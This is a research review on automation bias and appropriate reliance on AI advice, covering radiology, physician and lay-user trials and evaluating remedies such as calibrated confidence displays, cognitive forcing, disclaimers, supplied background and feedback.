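AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI wrongly indicated that some mammograms showed no cancer. Radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. They were also less likely to look directly at the cancers, and looked for less time. This suggests that many of the misses happened because radiologists searched less, as the students did with their gauges, rather than because they saw the cancer and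 deferred to the AI. Searching less after an all-clear is sensible if the AI rarely misses a cancer, so whether these radiologists relied on it too much depends on how often its all-clears were right.

Two randomised trials tested physicians with language models. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, summarises one in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group's suggestions included deliberate, clinically significant errors, while the other group's had no deliberate errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the suggestions, and the group given errors scored significantly lower.

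This result shows that physicians used the suggestions, but it is weaker evidence that the errors misled them. If correct suggestions help, the group with errors will score lower even if physicians reject every wrong one, because it gets fewer correct suggestions. Only a third group without AI could show whether the errors made physicians perform worse than they would have alone.

A later preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of the scores given by three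 language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so even physicians trained in using AI benefited from a warning about particular answers. The average score does not show whether they rejected more errors or accepted more good advice, or whether the benchmark figure contributed to the improvement. The ratings may have discriminated well between right and wrong recommendations, but six recommendations are far too few to establish whether the ratings were calibrated.

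### What planted errors can establish

Researchers plant errors so that every participant faces the same mistakes, but this makes errors far more common than users have reason to expect. The aid failed on 12% of events in the flight simulator, the suggested ratings were wrong for 30% of the mammograms, and half of the recommendations in the 2026 trial were wrong.

Suppose a physician has found that, for a certain kind of case, a chatbot is right 90% of the time and she is right 75% of the time on her own. If she has no other evidence, following the chatbot is a good policy in ordinary work. But in an experiment where half of its answers are wrong, her beliefs about its accuracy are no longer calibrated. The same policy then makes her wrong half the time, and the researchers will count all of those errors as over-reliance.

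Planted errors also lack the low confidence score that a real model might have attached to them. In the thousand-answer example, 120 of the model's 190 errors had a score of only 60%, and a careful user could have checked them. An error that a researcher inserts into a confident recommendation is more like one of the 70 errors that scored 90%. These studies therefore show that trained people often accept wrong advice when nothing marks it as doubtful, but not how often the same people would accept it if they had calibrated scores that separated doubtful answers from sound ones.

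### Radiologists given probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used a real model's predictions instead of planting errors. They recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both.

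The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its performance, saw its output for 50 example patients and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Of the 227 radiologists, 159 assessed each patient only once. Another 33 assessed every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeat assessments let the researchers see how the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed.

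The researchers treated a finding as truly present if five experienced chest radiologists gave it an average probability above 50%. This standard is expert opinion, not proof of disease, but the main results held under several other definitions. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its predictions with theirs would have raised the AUC to 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's fell by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the experts' diagnosis.

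The average combined gains and losses in accuracy. Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but made them less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but made those who had been confident that a finding was absent less accurate. An ideal user would never do worse on average with extra information, because they could ignore anything useless. Radiologists must therefore have misunderstood what the AI's probabilities meant or combined them badly with their own estimates.

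To find out which mistakes they made, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

$$\log(\text{final odds})=b\,\log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio})+d\,\log(\text{own odds})$$

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the AI's score is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal user gives their own opinion and the AI a weight of 1 each, and adjusts the likelihood ratio for anything they already know from the same evidence. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI only 0.26. They also didn't adjust for having looked at the same X-ray as the AI.

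Agarwal and colleagues call the low weight on the AI *automation neglect*. It is a form of under-reliance, whereas the studies with planted errors mostly found over-reliance. The two results are compatible because someone can give the AI too little weight overall and still change a right answer when the AI is wrong. Studies that focus on planted errors will mainly show the changes for the worse.

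The study does not establish how much of the low weight given to the AI was the radiologists' fault. Its main results include the AI's AUC but not its ECE. The analysis judged each score by how informative it was, not by its face value. If 90% of the cases scored at 70% were in fact positive, a radiologist who took the score at face value would appear to underweight the AI, even though the error was in the score. The researchers also leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from wrong beliefs about the AI. Such beliefs would be a failure of user calibration.

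The main pattern was much the same after the researchers corrected each radiologist's probabilities to match how often such findings were present, so poorly calibrated self-confidence does not explain it. Poor calibration may still explain some of the differences between radiologists, about 48% of whom improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. They also cite a 2024 analysis of their data by Yu and others, which found that experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit.

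### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating an AI as an independent source can mislead a radiologist even if every stated probability is calibrated. Suppose a finding is equally likely to be present or absent. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely to appear if the finding is present, so her odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The AI also gives odds of 4 to 1 that the finding is present.

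If the AI's prediction rests on separate evidence, such as a blood test whose errors are unrelated to those of the X-ray, the two 4 to 1 odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI merely detected the same shadow as the radiologist, the odds remain 4 to 1, and a radiologist who arrives at 94% has counted the shadow twice. Neither model calibration nor user calibration has failed, since she may know exactly how often she and the AI are each right without knowing how much their evidence overlaps.

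| | AI has independent evidence | AI repeats the radiologist's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct odds | 16 to 1 (94%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| Treats the AI as independent, with full weight | 16 to 1 (94%) | 16 to 1 (94%) |
| Treats the AI as independent, with the estimated weights | 4.9 to 1 (83%) | 4.9 to 1 (83%) |

With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the two mistakes nearly cancel out when the AI repeats the radiologist's evidence, because she counts the shadow twice but gives it little weight the second time. When the AI has independent evidence, the low weight means she misses most of what she could have learned from it.

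The mistakes do not cancel when the AI disagrees with the radiologist. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Alone, that score is evidence for the finding, since it raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. But she has already studied the same X-ray and thinks the chance is 50%. If the AI reads the image more accurately than she does, its score is a reason for her to lower her estimate. If she treats the score as new evidence, she instead raises her estimate to 59% with the estimated weights and 79% with full weight, so telling her to trust the AI more would make this mistake worse.

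The real radiologists showed the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, although an ideal user would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted assessments by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's prediction as independent:

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the experts' diagnosis with AI |
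|---|---|---|
| Moves the radiologist the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the radiologist the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the radiologist the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative change is an improvement. The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by how common they were, which is why there was no average benefit. Underweighting alone could not produce the results in the last two rows, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still gets closer to the right answer.

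Double counting remains a better explanation than fear of being sued. That fear might make radiologists willing to raise a probability after seeing the AI's but not to lower it. But they did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and this made them more accurate. The evidence for double counting does, however, depend on a statistical estimate of what radiologists had already taken from each X-ray.

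Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide which cases. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best arrangement usually gave a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. If missing a finding was considered harmful enough, radiologists decided 51% of the cases, mostly without the AI. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the AI. The argument for separating radiologists from the AI therefore depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes, and the experiment was too short to show whether they would learn to avoid them.

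### From experiments to everyday use

None of these studies observed people acting on an AI's stated confidence during ordinary work. The pilots flew simulated flights, and the doctors assessed past or fictitious patients. The radiology experiment was realistic in that its participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and paying for accuracy made no significant difference. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that employers' rules, feedback and legal liability could all change how people use an AI at work.

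AI use also extends far beyond trained professionals. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. They treat automation bias as a risk to human autonomy, which they class as a systemic risk rather than a malfunction. That fits the flight simulator evidence, where people stopped watching their instruments while using an aid that was usually right.

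They also describe the abilities of current systems as "jagged", since a system may solve expert-level mathematics problems and still miscount the objects in a picture. This makes user calibration harder outside the laboratory, because people expect someone who can do a hard task to manage an easy one, and that expectation can fail with these systems. The experiments on professionals each used a single kind of task, so participants did not have to work out which tasks the AI could do well.

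Records of everyday use could show whether the laboratory results hold. For each case, researchers would need to know what the user thought before seeing the score, what score the user saw, what the user decided, and whether the AI turned out to be right.

The right answer is often unknown for the cases that matter. Agarwal and colleagues note that many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, and that doctors order tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Suppose a calibrated AI gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of disease. Radiologists follow up 40 of them, of whom 24 are ill, and dismiss the other 60, of whom 16 are ill. An auditor who checked only the patients who had follow-up would find disease in 60% of them and conclude that the AI's scores were too low. The auditor would also miss all 16 cases of under-reliance, because nobody tested those patients.

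Incident reports have a different weakness, because they are usually written after something has gone wrong. If a doctor acts on a diagnosis with a score of 90% that proves wrong, investigators cannot conclude from the report alone that either the doctor or the model was at fault, since even a calibrated model makes some confident mistakes. To judge the doctor's reliance, they would need to know what other evidence was available and how often the same policy had worked. For the patients whom radiologists dismissed, a hospital could collect the missing data by sending a random sample for further tests or a second reading. It could then estimate how often patients given a 40% score by the AI were ill, and how many ill patients its radiologists were sending home.

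## Trials of ways to correct the user's reliance

A remedy for over-reliance can appear to work only because it makes people follow the AI less often. In the yes/no example, suppose a user always switches to the model's answer when they disagree, until a warning makes her switch in only a random half of those cases. Her over-reliance falls from 100% to 50%, but her under-reliance rises from 0% to 50%, and she gets no more answers right than before. If a trial measured only over-reliance, the warning would look like a success.

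### Confidence shown as a frequency

One remedy for users who misread percentages is to show confidence as a count, since earlier research found that people often reason better about counts. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested this with 50 people who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Participants classified 15 images of skin lesions, three of them cancers, as benign or cancerous. For each image, they gave their own answer, saw a neural network's answer and then made a final decision, without learning which answers were right. The network was right on 12 of the 15.

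One group saw no confidence information, and the others saw the network's raw score, a calibrated score, or the calibrated score expressed as a frequency. Where the calibrated score was shown as "AI Confidence: 72", people given the frequency version read that in 100 samples like this one, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign.

| Display | Did people switch more when the AI was more confident? | Switched to wrong advice |
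|---|---|---|
| No confidence | No clear relationship | 8 of 18 times |
| Raw percentage | No clear relationship | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | No clear relationship | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated frequency | Yes | 12 of 21 |

Only the frequency display led people to use the AI's confidence, but it did not reduce over-reliance, partly because of the model's errors. In one of its three mistakes, the model classified a cancer as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had recognised the cancer on their own. Anyone who followed the AI more when it was more confident would have been especially likely to give up a right answer in that case.

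Cao and colleagues' counts show under-reliance for all four groups together, although the team did not measure it for each display. People switched in 154 of the 289 cases where the AI was right and they had been wrong, and in 46 of the 86 cases where the AI was wrong and they had been right. Both rates are 53%, so the participants as a whole were no better than chance at choosing when to switch.

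Frequencies made people more cautious when the AI agreed with them. When a participant and the AI made the same mistake, the participant's confidence rose by about 13 points with no score and fell by 2.5 points with the frequency. Calibrated percentages also had a drawback, because people who ended up with the right answer after a disagreement lost about 13 points of confidence with the percentage but gained about one point with the frequency.

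It is hard to say whether the counts themselves made the difference. If the AI gives 100 lesions a calibrated 72% chance of being benign, about 72 of them should be benign. The display instead squared the score and showed 51 in 100. Squaring spreads the numbers out, so scores of 60% and 90% would become 36 and 81 in 100. People may have responded to this wider spread, as they may have with the stretched rain and loan scores. With about a dozen people in each group, the study is also too small to rule out a modest effect on over-reliance. Users reported understanding the frequency about as well as the calibrated percentage, rating their understanding at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.8.

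### Making people think first

Clearer confidence scores do little for someone who accepts advice without thinking. *Cognitive forcing* is meant to interrupt that habit, for example by making people answer before they see the AI's advice or wait for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary displays of AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing reduced over-reliance, and the benefit was greater for people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they are motivated to do demanding mental work. But as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out, forcing also made people follow correct advice less often.

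Later trials have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites one in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias the recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. If that pattern is general, forcing is least helpful for the people most inclined to accept advice without checking it.

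Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer work. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that produced both a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both seemed no better and possibly worse.

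Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful. According to Ghosh and colleagues, people in the earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues also tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose its design by user preference could easily reject the one that worked. Ghosh and colleagues' participants may have become more cautious about good drafts as well as bad ones, but the study was not designed to measure under-reliance.

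People who answer first can also treat the AI's agreement as proof that they are right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams. For some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Overall, the teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from right suggestions, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases. But when one AI shared a team's wrong answer and the other AI was right, the teams missed 64.5% of those opportunities.

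When a team and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was close to useless for telling who was right. The tournament therefore shows that the models discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers, as well as that the users were biased. Because every team answered first, the tournament cannot show how much that rule helped.

Evidence is mixed on whether raising the stakes reduces over-reliance on AI. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points and made people less willing to say that they did not know. Raising the stakes did not clearly change either effect, but it somewhat reduced overconfidence. Advice raised people's confidence by about 46 points without the added stakes and by about 36 with them. *Is That Clear?* (2026), however, cites research in which making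 checking more worthwhile reduced over-reliance. The results may differ because an incentive can work only if people have some way to find the error.

### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in a preregistered experiment with 400 people in the United States. They gave each person four questions. Two were difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with five possible answers each. The other two asked how many chickpeas were in one photographed jar (403) and how many jellybeans were in another (856).

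Participants answered each question, saw advice that GPT-4o had generated, and answered again. They could earn a bonus for accuracy at both stages. Half of the LSAT advice was wrong by design. For the jars, the advice ranged from far too low to far too high. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the advice:

- ordinary advice, with a recommended answer and an explanation
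- the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information"
- the same advice with uncertain words in red or pink, based on the probability the model had given each token
- *implicit answer*, which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer it supported

Bo and colleagues measured reliance with adapted versions of RAIR and RSR, using only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. For the LSAT, they counted following any wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the first answer had also been wrong. For the jars, advice was good if following it would have brought the estimate closer to the true number. In the rates below, any move towards the advice counts as reliance.

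| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: over-reliance | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| LSAT: under-reliance | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Jars: over-reliance | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| Jars: under-reliance | 9% | 9% | 7% | 33% |

On the LSAT, highlighting and the implicit answer clearly reduced over-reliance. Under-reliance was higher with both, although those increases could be due to chance. The drawback of the implicit answer was clearest on the jars, where over-reliance fell by 28 points but under-reliance rose by 24, probably because many people kept their own estimate instead of doing the final calculation. On the same task, only 30% of people who saw highlighting adopted good advice in full, compared with 47% of those who saw ordinary advice.

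Only the disclaimer group had lower rates of both errors on the LSAT. Bo and colleagues divided how often each group followed good advice by how often it followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both equally often. The ratio was 1.17 with ordinary advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04).

Such a ratio can overstate how well people who rarely follow advice tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows 20% of good advice and 10% of bad advice has a ratio of 2. Someone who follows 90% and 50% has a ratio of only 1.8, even though the difference between the two rates is four times as large. This problem does not explain the disclaimer's result, because the difference also grew, from 10 points to 27. But the researchers tested the ratio 12 times, across three remedies and several definitions of reliance, and this was the only significant improvement. One result at p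 = 0.04 among 12 would not be surprising even if none of the remedies worked. The disclaimer did not clearly improve reliance in the task with the jars.

None of the remedies clearly improved people's final answers on either task. On the LSAT task, accuracy across all groups rose from 36% to 46% after advice. Always accepting the AI's answer would have given 50%, and always choosing the better of the two answers would have given 62%. On the jar task, the average error was 46% before advice and 47% after it. Always choosing the better estimate would have reduced it to 29%.

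Every participant had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. People who saw ordinary advice still followed 56% of the wrong LSAT advice, so answering first was not enough to prevent overreliance. Because so much of the advice was wrong, participants also benefited from being cautious, as in the studies with planted errors.

### Greater confidence after wrong decisions

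Participants in the same experiment also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the LSAT, confidence rose more when people had relied wrongly, by following wrong advice or rejecting right advice, than when they had relied appropriately (p = 0.02). When each group was analyzed separately, this difference was significant only with highlighting, which was meant to make people more aware of uncertainty.

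Confidence tended to rise more when people followed the advice than when they rejected it. Going by the rates for ordinary advice, people had followed the AI in about three-quarters of their wrong decisions but only about half of their right ones. Confidence would therefore rise more after wrong decisions even if right and wrong advice were equally reassuring, so the larger rise does not necessarily mean that people found wrong advice especially convincing.

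A better test looks only at people who followed the advice. Among them, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence from wrong advice than from right advice (p = 0.04), as well-calibrated users should. With highlighting and the implicit answer, confidence rose slightly more after wrong advice, but these differences could be due to chance. In the jar task, only the implicit answer made confidence rise more after right decisions than after wrong ones. This is a practical problem whatever its cause, because people who feel surer of a mistake they have just accepted have less reason to check it later.

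The disclaimer added little to the time people took, and highlighting added more. With the implicit answer, the time people spent on the jar advice, relative to their first answer, nearly doubled. All three remedies made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. Highlighting had raised agreement with the AI in the study of medical questions by Villavicencio and colleagues but lowered it here. It did not clearly make people better at choosing when to follow the AI in either study.

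The disclaimer is attractive because it is easy to add, but its effect may not last. Each participant saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues warn of *alarm fatigue*, in which people learn to ignore a warning that appears whether or not anything is wrong.

### Explanations and missing background

A user may also want to check an answer but lack the means. Explanations are a common remedy, but they can make wrong answers more persuasive. The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations from language models increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. It also cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations were not enough to protect the clinicians, but the result doesn't show that they did harm, because the figure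 includes the effect of the biased advice.

The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* likewise did not help people spot the AI's errors. Showing the explanations with a separate recommendation for each type of data the AI had used raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% that people would have scored by always accepting the AI's advice.

Explanations seem more likely to help when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A marked route through a maze could meet that condition, because following a path is easier than finding one, but a long argument for a medical diagnosis may not. *Is That Clear?* cites a study in which people were better at rejecting a language model's wrong answers when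 they had sources. This fits the same pattern, since sources let people check an answer against something other than the model's own reasoning.

Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, tested what happens when people get exactly the information they need. In one example, the question is which non-Swedish actress starred in a certain film. The AI answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a paragraph about the film that does not mention her nationality. A reader who doesn't know that she is Swedish cannot see the mistake without the missing background, which is a second paragraph with her nationality.

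The analysis covered 95 people, who each judged ten of the AI's answers, of which seven were right and three were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of information.

| | Without background | With background |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong answers | 61% | 47% |
| Agreed with right answers | 89% | 88% |
| Judgements right | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence in right judgements (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 4.49 |
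| Confidence in wrong judgements (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.89 |

Background reduced over-reliance by 14 points and left under-reliance almost unchanged, a better balance than most forcing designs achieved. The small gain in overall accuracy could be due to chance, partly because only three of the ten answers were wrong. But users had to read a second paragraph for every question. Highlighting the important sentences, which should have made the reading easier, did not reduce over-reliance any further.

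Goyal and colleagues warn that background also made people more confident in their wrong judgements, though the evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.03, when the study's own threshold was 0.01). Confidence in right judgements rose at least as much, so the gap between the two grew slightly, from 0.50 to 0.60. People who saw background therefore did not become worse at sensing when they were wrong, and they made somewhat fewer mistakes.

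The researchers also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because they took the background from a data set that identifies the paragraphs needed for each question. A real system would have to find those paragraphs itself. If it searched for evidence the same way it produced its answer, it might miss the fact that would expose the error.

### Disclosing limits, and Article 14

Telling people in advance what an AI cannot do takes less work than giving them evidence for every answer. Ventura and colleagues tried this in their study of 418 lay people and an AI that classified skin lesions. One group saw no examples of the AI's predictions beforehand. Three other groups saw two predictions in which the AI was confident, two in which it was not, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's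 prediction for the same lesion.

People noticed the disclosure, but it had little consistent effect on their trust. The group that learned about the limitations rated single predictions differently from the group with no examples, but the difference on the questionnaire about the whole system disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics before the study. Whether the examples showed a confident or an unconfident AI made no difference. Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but they never learned the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

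The study did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance, but the disclosure would have been hard to act on. Knowing that a blurred photograph can mislead the AI does not help someone identify which of 15 clear photographs it has misjudged.

European law relies partly on awareness of this kind. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias. The article does not mention the opposite tendency, to reject good output. An amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

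There is little evidence that knowing an AI can be wrong is enough to correct a user's reliance on it. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could give wrong instructions, yet they followed about four of its six wrong instructions. In the second city experiment, a warning about miscalibrated scores led participants to accept less wrong advice but also to reject more right advice. The best result in favour of awareness is the disclaimer's effect on two LSAT questions. On the other side, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in *Medical Education* titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*.

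Besides awareness of automation bias, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. These requirements allow for better-supported remedies, such as evidence that lets an overseer check an answer. But a provider could also try to meet the automation bias requirement with a paragraph in the manual, and the trials give no reason to expect that to help much.

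### Practice with feedback

People who learn after each decision whether the AI was right can discover its limits. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments in which people talked with AI assistants that had been more or less helpful in earlier rounds. In one experiment, participants received feedback after each conversation, and their reliance on the helpful and unhelpful assistants diverged. In the other, participants received no feedback. The assistants remained highly persuasive however unhelpful they had been, and people's reliance did not change over the rounds.

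Even without feedback, participants' ratings of the assistants somewhat reflected how helpful each had been, so people may have sensed that an assistant was poor and still let it persuade them. Their behaviour changed when they received feedback. But the experiments compared how much people relied on each assistant overall, and someone who learns to distrust an unhelpful assistant may also reject its occasional good advice.

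*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reviews many experiments and finds a similar pattern. It measures synergy, which is positive when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. When people saw explanations but received no feedback, synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31 standard deviations across 148 results. When they received both explanations and feedback, it was +0.30 across 24 results, but the uncertainty range was −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero. The experiments differed in their tasks and AIs, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

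The quiz teams' error rate on questions they answered with AI help also fell, from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Teams could "mute" an AI to stop it answering other questions on its own, and Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing so than they would have by leaving their AIs active. Most muting came later than would have been best, after an AI might already have lost the team points. But the study had no comparison group without feedback. Teams also chose new AIs before each round, so part of their improvement may have come from choosing better AIs rather than from relying on them better.

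In the earlier study by Ma and colleagues, practice with feedback on people's own answers reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance, and much of the benefit seemed to come from learning the task. Both kinds of feedback require knowing the right answers. Researchers know these in advance, but a hospital may have to pay for further tests to find them.

It is also uncertain how long the benefits last. The experiments with helpful and unhelpful assistants tested people straight after practice, and Ma and colleagues gave people the AI straight after training. The closest evidence about longer periods concerns false claims, not reliance on AI. According to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), the effects of training people to deal with misinformation have usually faded within weeks or months where researchers have checked. But people who learned rules for judging claims about medical treatments,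 in school lessons or from a podcast, still benefited a year later.

Working with an AI does not necessarily train people to judge without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether items were true or false over four weeks. Discussing an item with a chatbot raised their accuracy on it by about 21 percentage points. But they gained no lasting ability to judge items alone, and their accuracy on new items straight after using the chatbot fell over the weeks.

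Lasting effects could also be harmful, because feedback teaches people how reliable a particular AI is on particular tasks, and an update can change that reliability. Someone who learned last year that a model gets dates wrong may go on rejecting its dates after the developer has fixed the problem. A useful trial would retest people months later, some with the same AI and others with an updated one, and separately count how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.
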